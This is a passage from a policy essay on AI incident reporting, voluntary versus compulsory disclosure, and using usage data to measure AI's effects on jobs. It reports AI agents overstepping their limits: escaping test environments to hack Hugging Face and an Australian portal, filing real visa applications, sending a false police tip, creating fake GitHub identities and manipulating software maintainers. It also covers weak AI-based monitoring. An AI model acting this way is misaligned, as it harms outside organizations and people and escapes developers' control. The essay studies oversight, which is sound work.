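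Companies can therefore ignore the only rules in the table that clearly cover near misses, and the binding rules apply mainly after severe harm. Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois will do little to change this. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the three states' threshold.

### Three cases from 2026

The summer of 2026 tested these rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations or websites, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

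In July, in one of the year's best-known AI incidents, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, published a technical report and let METR investigate, and METR published its findings on 26 August. The AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an inquiry. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to tell the AI Office anything, since the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the EU's definition. In California, where a reporting law was already in force, officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

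An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, which publishes data about the country's public health insurance. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first. A month is about twice the time that SB 53 allows and ten times the 72 hours in the New York and Illinois laws, but none of the three clearly applied. Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to notify officials in California, not Australia. The federal practices advise companies to coordinate with affected parties, but the agencies published them only in October.

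Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October, more than four months after the first application and over five weeks after the last. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

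The visa case shows most clearly why the new definition is useful. Nobody hacked the model, and the model did not hack the State Department, so there would have been little to put in a cybersecurity report. The episode also did not cause the kind of harm that the May slides required. Hoefer thinks it looks much like a control incident as the agencies now define it. But the agencies' document is voluntary, and they published it eight days after Anthropic had told the department about the episode, so no rule clearly required Anthropic to report it.

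Letting companies decide whether to disclose incidents produces uneven results. Anthropic went to the government on its own initiative. When Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### When the clock starts

A legal deadline usually runs from the day a company discovers an incident, which can be long after it happened. Hoefer describes another Anthropic case, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. They complained that the incident had taken roughly two months to detect and report.

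Almost all of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incident. A 24-hour deadline from discovery would have saved the police only a few days. Such a deadline is also easiest to meet for developers with poor monitoring, because they discover few incidents. A government could partly correct for this by requiring every report to say when the event happened, when the developer detected it and when the developer told those affected. It could then see how long the developer took to detect the event and how long it took to disclose it.

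Developers may well be missing many incidents. Johnson writes that many of the companies' own researchers consider it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes happened over the summer. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in test environments, because people cannot read that much data. The federal practices warn against relying on AI monitors alone. If the number of escapes is anywhere near what those researchers consider possible, the reported incidents are a small and probably unrepresentative sample, and better monitoring would sharply increase the count even if models behaved the same way.

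### A demand without a penalty

In response to the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, said on 9 October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Aydogan, citing Axios, reports that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes it as the task force's first "action".

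Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. It assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report incidents such as breaches and hacks to federal officials. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

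NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices the next day. Within a week, one part of the government had called reporting an obligation and another had treated it as voluntary. Hoefer explains that the task force is interested in all incidents involving advanced models, including jailbreaks, while the three agencies deal in more detail with models that cross their own limits.

The agencies advise companies not only to notify the federal government but also to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting the systems. Without records of this kind, officials may learn little from a prompt report beyond the fact that something happened.

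The task force's process seems to have produced little so far. In early November, Hoefer named the official responsible for designing it but described no working system. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report escapes. The 120 days end by mid-February 2027, so it is too early to call the effort a failure.

The history of cyber reporting suggests that it could take much longer. Congress passed CIRCIA, the law with the 72-hour deadline for critical infrastructure, in 2022. More than four years later, the rule implementing it was still awaiting White House review, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. In the meantime, CISA expanded its reporting form with fields based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Officials working on AI incidents could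 likewise develop a common format while they wait for the power to require reports.

### Seven recommendations

Kara's brief for GovAI addresses the gaps that these cases revealed. It notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached and the developers' own announcements, although several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. It makes seven recommendations:

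1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, so that investigators can establish whose agent did what.
5. Specify what data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.
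7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would change what information the government receives. Models caused both the Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications during tests, and neither case involved death or injury. A law that requires reports only after severe harm will therefore miss similar cases.

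The third, fifth and seventh recommendations are about learning from the reports. OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but according to the brief, such voluntary investigations had a limited scope and left important questions unanswered. The EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Even a compulsory investigation may not establish why the agents acted as they did if their logs are gone by the time an investigator asks for them.

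GovAI's first recommendation conflicts with the designs from Stanford and The Future Society, which both make reports of near misses voluntary. Gailmard and colleagues would have a strong objection to compulsory reports, because hundreds or thousands of escapes in one summer might produce the flood of reports they warn about. But under a voluntary scheme, the companies could have chosen not to report the Hugging Face and visa application incidents, which are the kind of events a government most needs to hear about before something worse happens.

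The volume of incident reports is probably manageable for frontier developers because there are so few of them. Each could send a monthly count of minor near misses in a standard format and write a full report only on the serious ones. This would require a severity scale, which the federal agencies have yet to agree on. The same rule would work badly for the thousands of companies that build products on AI models, for which Stanford's narrow core makes more sense.

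Kara's version would also cost more than the system that Stanford HAI describes, because independent investigators need technical skill and access, and someone has to check months later that a developer made the changes it promised. A government could still start with the reports and add investigations as it gained staff, but it should expect the reports to be less useful than the investigations.

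### Harm without an incident

Incident reports work best when something identifiable happens at a particular time, but many of AI's effects don't involve such an event. In the invented CV-screening example, a model with a 3-point bias deprived one group of applicants of up to 14,400 shortlistings a month. Nobody had an incident to report, because each of those applicants received an ordinary rejection, the employer saw nothing unusual and the software worked as it did every day.

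The same is true of translators who gradually lose work, or employees who lose a skill because they no longer practise it. A near-miss category doesn't help, because there is no near miss to report either. Audits, surveys and employment statistics are better at finding these effects. A reporting system could even mislead officials, who might take a lack of reports about skills or wages to mean that no harm was occurring.

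Incident reports also leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that customers trust aviation partly because the government knows how safe flying is per mile. Incident counts are little help in judging whether AI is becoming safer unless there is a comparable measure of how much AI is used.

The number of AI incidents recorded in the OECD's database, for example, rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. That same increase would mean that incidents per use fell by about a quarter if AI use doubled over that period, or rose by about a quarter if use grew by only a fifth.

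For products on sale, the companies that host models could provide usage figures by reporting how many requests they process. For internal agents, only the developer knows how many ran, for how long and with what permissions. Ten control incidents in a thousand runs would be alarming, while ten in a hundred million might mean good control or poor detection. To interpret an incident count, a government would need the developer's usage figures and the share of planted test incidents that the developer's monitors catch.

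## The case for voluntary disclosure and against compulsory data collection

Some officials, trade groups and free-market institutes would let developers choose whether to give a government figures on their internal agents. The federal government has mostly taken this view since January 2025. When six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that "they understand that they have to self-police", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). According to Basu, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the commercial reason: "Safety is how trust is earned."

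The argument for voluntary disclosure is that a company has to persuade customers that its products are safe, so it will disclose what they need to know, and can do so sooner than a legislature can write a rule. Voluntary commitments can indeed come together quickly. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about the pledge at a state dinner only a week before the signing. The rule under the 2022 law on cyber incidents, by contrast, is still unfinished. But according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg also drafted the text of the pledge, and Meta is one of the companies it covers.

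### What reporting costs

Complaints about the cost of compulsory reporting mostly concern small companies and differing state laws. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 order as protection from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that the states had created. States set different deadlines for reporting incidents, and a developer's lawyers must check each state's definition of an incident to know whether to report at all.

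Complying with a reporting duty costs roughly the same whatever the size of the company. Suppose it takes two employees who together cost $400,000 a year. A developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 0.08% of it on reporting, and a start-up with revenue of $2 million would spend 20%.

Legislators can avoid this by exempting small companies, much as California reserved the heaviest duties in SB 53 for the largest developers. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Sacks and his allies for repeatedly predicting that laws that applied only to the biggest companies would ruin "little tech". The objection to differing state laws is also an argument for a single national law. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump White House and a critic of its recent AI policy, thinks frontier development "merits a preemptive federal law". The White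 House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws, but without creating new regulatory bodies, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

Voluntary schemes can also hurt small companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that outside assessments could become too expensive for smaller developers, though her own firm sells them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that small developers also worry customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". A voluntary scheme can harm a company just because it had no part in the talks where officials and its larger rivals agreed on the terms.

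### Secrets in government hands

A developer's training methods and plans for its next model are very valuable to its competitors. Officials who read them may leak them or later go to work for a rival. US law offers some protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals data it had promised to keep confidential. However, compensation cannot make a leaked training method secret again.

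In the same ruling, the Court also held that the government may require data as a condition of selling a product, and may later use or disclose it, if the company knew the terms when it submitted the data. Commercial secrecy is therefore a weak reason to oppose all collection, though it is a reason to write the terms carefully.

Theft is a harder problem. A thief who wants to know how every developer's safeguards fail must now break into several companies, but a government database might hold all of that information. Even agencies that specialize in security can be hacked. In January 2024, hackers got into a system where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it could not rule out that they had seen the files, so it had to warn the companies.

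Some critics worry more about what the government would do. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, welcomed the June 2026 order on early access to models but disliked the role it gave to intelligence agencies. He thought having them review models "could easily undermine trust in and demand for US AI models" abroad, and wanted a civilian agency to do the core work.

How much a thief or an abusive official could gain depends on what data the government asks for. Knowing the share of planted attacks that a monitor caught would help an attacker little, while a description of the attacks it missed would help a great deal. A government could collect the share as a routine statistic and look at the description on the developer's premises.

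Making disclosure voluntary does not make the data safer. Under the June order, companies may lend the government their unreleased models, which are far more sensitive than a quarterly summary of risks. Nolan reports that officials plan to keep these models in high-security environments and log access in detail. The same precautions would work equally well for data that the law required companies to share.

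### What the law allows

In the United States, the right to free speech includes a right not to speak, and companies have used it to challenge reporting laws. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged a California law that required online services to write reports on how they might expose children to harmful content. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court kept that requirement on hold because it probably violated the First Amendment. The next month, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against another California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

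A developer could make a similar argument about a duty to assess whether its chatbot spreads extremist views. Sacks raised a related worry about federal testing when he defended the June order. He said the order did not cover every new model, and that oversight that broad would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

But the judges in the NetChoice case added that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be unproblematic. They objected because California wanted companies' opinions about speech that the state disliked. By that reasoning, a government can fairly safely ask how many agents a developer ran in March and how long it took to stop one that escaped. Asking how harmful the developer thinks its model's political answers are would be legally riskier. Most of the indicators that researchers want about risk management are factual, but some questions about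 social impact are closer to asking for opinions.

The limits on presidential power matter more to what the federal government has done so far. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers. Congress passed the act in 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War, and it lets a president gather information about industries that matter for national defence. Critics thought that using it for safety tests of general-purpose chatbots stretched this purpose too far. A statute that explicitly covered AI developers would answer that objection, but not the one about speech.

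### Measures that go out of date

A law has to state what companies must report, and in AI the right answer changes quickly. For example, the 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and California's SB 53 uses the same number. If developers learned each year to train an equally capable model with half as much computing power, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2023 would need only an eighth of that in 2026, and its developer would have nothing to report. The test for which models the June order covers is classified, and Ball bet that this was because officials could not agree on anything better than the same threshold.

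A bad measure can also do harm by misdirecting effort. If the law requires developers to report how many red-teaming exercises they hold, they will hold more of them and may spend less on monitoring, which they don't have to report.

This seems to me the best of the five arguments, but it supports flexible rules better than it supports no rules.

A legislature can set the purpose of the reports and let an agency revise the questions each year, just as statistical offices revise the basket of goods used to measure inflation. A government that waits also cannot go back and collect figures for the years it missed, whereas it can improve a flawed data series later.

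### A year of compulsory reports

The US federal government has tried compulsory reporting once. Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring developers to share information, including safety test results, and the administration began implementing the requirement in January 2024. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quotes Ben Buchanan, then the White House adviser on AI, as saying the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not have to follow a common standard, which NIST had yet to develop.

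In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

The public record contains little about what officials learned from the reports. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) counts more than a hundred actions that agencies completed on schedule in the order's first year, but that doesn't show that the reports changed any decision. Opponents can fairly point out that the scheme had no visible benefit. Supporters can reply that a year without a common format was too short to produce a useful series of reports. The episode is better evidence about durability, because when a reporting duty rests on an executive order, the next president can end it on their first day in office.

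### Thirty days of early access

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 relies on cooperation. It told agencies to devise a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, developers may give the government confidential access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order states that it is not intended to create a licensing requirement.

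The administration agreed on the framework with leading companies in August but has not published it, although advocacy groups asked it to in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). According to Nolan's sources, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, and appears to leave out open-weight models. Officials reportedly want each model as close to launch-ready as possible.

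The government should therefore learn something useful from the framework about the hacking capabilities of a few products shortly before their release. The framework is a poor source of information on internal deployment, because a developer may have used a model for months before it is ready to launch. It also collects no data on jobs or other effects on society.

It is also debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement law, says companies will need to take part if they want federal business. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who would accept narrow incident reporting, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another free-market group, found that the order set no firm deadline for the government to decide whether a model is covered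 or to advise on which partners may have the model. He thought these gaps "could be used to pick winners and losers", but that the order might still be better than the informal practice before it.

These objections come from people who generally distrust regulation, and they apply to informal pressure at least as much as to law. A company that is afraid to refuse an official's request lacks the protections it would have under a statute, which it could read in advance and challenge in court.

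### What the Accord contains

Under the Accord of 29 September 2026, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", each company commits to four layers of controls and audits. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the wording. On 3 December, the signatories and the White House agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

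| Layer | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
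| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the control teams and from internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The findings go only to the board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, and that the text mentions no consequences for a company that breaks its commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best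 practices.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it. By February, such a group could check whether each company had hired an auditor and whether its board committee had met, but the four layers would give it no right to learn what the auditor found. The board commitment is also weak, since the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim to" hold the meeting.

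Desai mainly criticises the Accord for not specifying who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Stricter standards would favour accredited firms like hers, but the omission is plain from the text.

The Accord could still improve safety without informing any official. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. Those warnings had reached people with the power to act on them. Under the fourth layer, an independent committee would also receive reports, and it might have insisted on a response to the warnings. Directors can demand a response faster than a regulator can, and staff may write more frankly for them.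 The risk is that directors have the same commercial reasons as executives to keep going.

The text allows for a law, since "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. But if Congress enacted the four layers as written, companies would have to inform their boards but not the government.

### Britain's agreements and Labour's plan

Britain has relied on voluntary agreements for longer. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies including Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI agreed to cooperate with governments on testing advanced models before and after release. In early 2024 Peter Kyle, technology spokesman for Labour, then in opposition, said, "We will move from a voluntary code to a statutory code," according to Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*. Companies would have had to release all their test data, tell the government when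 they planned systems above a certain level of capability, and carry out safety tests with independent oversight. Tim Wright, a technology lawyer, called the plans "laudable at first blush" but said they needed much more work to avoid discouraging investment.

Labour won the election that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative programme, the new government promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models but listed no AI bill. In 2026 Britain was still making voluntary agreements, and Kyle's statutory code had evidently not replaced the voluntary one. The newsletter Superintelligence reports that Microsoft agreed to testing by the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart on the same day, and that the British agreement was deliberately broader.

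The agreements have produced information that no customer could have obtained. In July 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key safety filters switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and trying to manipulate people who maintain real software. The institute published the count and explained that the actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. A statute would probably have added little to this test.

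### What companies have volunteered

Much of what outsiders know about escaped agents also comes from voluntary disclosure. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization, according to Mascellino. The state laws probably would not have required any of these reports.

In each of these successes, the developer benefits from being open. Testers give it free expert help, and a company that announces its own incident can explain it before a journalist or a victim does. A developer gains much less by publishing the same unflattering measure every quarter in a format that lets customers compare it with its rivals. Neither the Accord nor the June order covers figures of that kind, or any data on how AI affects work. The October 2026 demand for incident reports suggests that even the White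 House does not expect voluntary disclosure to supply all the information it needs.

Voluntary schemes also miss whoever stays out. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the Accord.

Representative Lori Trahan, who thinks AI companies "should not be operating on the honor system", has proposed a compromise. She accepts that the federal government cannot verify every model and should not try. Instead, federally accredited private organizations would work inside frontier developers, assess their safety practices and call in federal or state enforcers when a company fell short. The proposal largely resembles the Accord's third layer, and it would keep most of a developer's secrets out of government files. But it would require auditors to be accredited, and a company could not stop them from reporting a serious failure to the authorities.

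## Can the collected data show what AI causes?

If companies handed over the usage data that Stein and colleagues want, a government could compare it with its own statistics on jobs, pay and public services. Stein and colleagues expect that officials could then infer causal connections between AI use and its effects on society. Doubters think officials would mostly find correlations, because much else changed while AI was spreading.

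Two of Stein and colleagues' examples suggest that whether the data can show what AI causes depends on the effect. They would infer AI's environmental impact from the number of requests, which is largely arithmetic because engineers can measure how much electricity a request uses. They would also predict economic disparities between men and women from how much each group uses AI. This inference is much weaker, because men and women also differ in occupation, working hours and other things that affect pay.

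Employment is the best test of the dispute because researchers have studied it most. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to its harmful effects into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. For example, a developer trains a model, a translation agency buys access, its staff translate contracts with it, the agency leaves a vacancy unfilled, and a language graduate ends up in a worse-paid job. Usage data covers diffusion and use, and payroll data covers impact. The decision not to fill the vacancy comes between these, and also depends on interest rates, customers and competitors.

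### How many businesses use AI

The main official source on AI adoption is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which produces new figures every two weeks. Between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Other methods give much higher figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, also weights firms by their number of employees, and Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals rather than firms.

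| What the figure counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in a business function | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| The same firms, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| People who use generative AI for work | About 41% | November 2025 |

The weighted figure is higher because large firms use AI more. But if the two surveys covered the same workforce, at least 9% of workers would be using AI at firms that say they don't use it. Differences between the surveys may explain part of this, and employees who use AI through personal accounts may explain the rest.

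The official series also has a break in November 2025, when the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A manufacturer that used a chatbot only in its accounts department could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December. The reported rate of AI use rose from about 9% in mid-2025 to about 18% at the end of the year, so anyone unaware of the change would think adoption had doubled in six months.

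A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how much a firm uses AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked in August 2026. A bakery that writes its newsletter with a chatbot would give the same answer as Anthropic.

### What developers publish about usage

Developers can measure the amount of use far better. According to its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) continuously samples conversations with its Claude models, sorts them by task with automated classifiers, and matches each task to the occupation whose workers usually do it. It also linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to samples of their sessions.

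Respondents who delegated most to Claude expected it to take over more of their tasks within a year, but they were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Early-career workers were the most worried about losing their jobs. This is evidence of what users expect, but it doesn't show that delegating work to AI protects anyone's job, because people who already feel secure may be more willing to delegate. The analysis also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

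The survey also showed a problem with inferring people's occupations from their conversations. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things. If a manager has Claude write a program, the session counts towards programming. A rise in programming sessions could therefore mean that programmers are getting more done, or that other people no longer need to ask programmers to write programs for them.

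Anthropic publishes figures for every US state and hundreds of occupations, which is close to what a regional comparison needs. But the figures cover only Claude, so a fall in use in one state might mean that people there switched to a competitor. They also leave out requests that businesses send to Claude through another company's servers. Anthropic has also had to change its methods as short chats gave way to long tasks by agents, which makes its reports harder to compare with each other.

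### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence of an effect on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared employment in these groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

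Overall employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%, so there was no sign of mass displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

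Some details of the pattern fit AI well:

- **Age.** Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, although a slump in those industries should have affected them too.
- **Hiring.** Firms did not lose more young workers than before. They hired fewer. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also describes few layoffs but reduced hiring.
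- **Type of use.** Employment fell where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless say their findings are descriptive, not estimates of a causal effect. Employment in more and less exposed jobs diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, so something other than generative AI can move the two groups apart. The later fall in the more exposed jobs isn't simply a correction of that divergence, because by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier relative position.

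Education is harder to separate from the effect of AI. In a longer-running sample of firms, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relative fall halved to 9 points. When they also controlled for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of roughly −19 to +3 points. That range includes both no effect and the original 18-point fall.

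These figures can't show whether adjusting for education is right. The adjustment removes a false AI effect if the market for graduates weakened for other reasons, but a real one if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at college. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence that AI is the cause.

The firms in the sample are also larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. A government with payroll records for the whole country could fix this sampling problem, but not the problem about education.

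### Graduates, wages and missing jobs

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures exposure to AI by college major, using the jobs that graduates in each subject took before AI spread, so graduates' later career choices don't change which group they are in. The version that the Census Bureau published in September 2026 finds initial declines of 5 percentage points in employment and 13% in earnings among the most exposed new graduates, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors. But if high interest rates made technology companies cut hiring, computer science graduates would have fared worse even without AI.

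The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weakness in the job market for young graduates. It points out that recent graduates are less likely to be in jobs that don't need a degree than those who graduated after the Great Recession were. This does not necessarily contradict the other studies, because AI could be hurting graduates in a few subjects without explaining much of the overall market.

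Findings on wages are harder to reconcile. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a white paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) combined Anthropic's usage data with pay and employment data for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They compared occupations with high and low AI use before and after 2023, and found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth where use was high but no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that employment changed but base pay did not.

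The findings on employment differ partly because the studies group workers differently. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment by less than 2%, which is easy to miss in a study of whole occupations. The difference in the findings on pay is harder to explain. Edlich and Slok find the largest effects among low earners and none among top earners. Pay for low earners had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown Edlich and Slok attribute to AI may be a return to normal.

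Systematic mistakes in Anthropic's classification of conversations would also introduce errors into both studies, because Edlich and Slok use the classification to measure exposure, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues use it to tell automation from assistance.

The largest recent figure comes from the simplest method. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) explains that the researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, and compared this with the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

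The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the assumed trend. If expected annual growth in white-collar jobs after 2019 were 0.3 percentage points lower, for demographic reasons for example, the expected total would be about 32.7 million and the shortfall about 0.8 million. The method also can't distinguish between causes, because the shortfall includes the effects of everything that happened after 2019. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes, but the Burning Glass Institute subtitled the report "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", which presents AI as the cause.

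A second finding in the report is better evidence, because it has a comparison group. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries with widespread AI use, but barely changed in the economy as a whole. But industries that use a lot of AI may also have overhired more during the pandemic.

RAISE US has an interest in the subject because it exists to help workers through the changes AI brings and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). This interest doesn't justify rejecting its figures, but it does make official ones desirable.

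### Comparing places that adopt at different times

Researchers could separate AI's effect from other changes if some places adopted it later than others. In an invented example, three regions have similar call centres. An AI tool that answers customers' questions reaches the North in January 2025 and the South in January 2026, and has not yet reached the West. The example's figures below show the number of call-centre workers aged 22 to 25, with each region's total in December 2024 set to 100.

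| Region | Tool arrives | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | January 2025 | 100 | 88 | 86 |
| South | January 2026 | 100 | 95 | 86 |
| West | Not yet | 100 | 95 | 93 |

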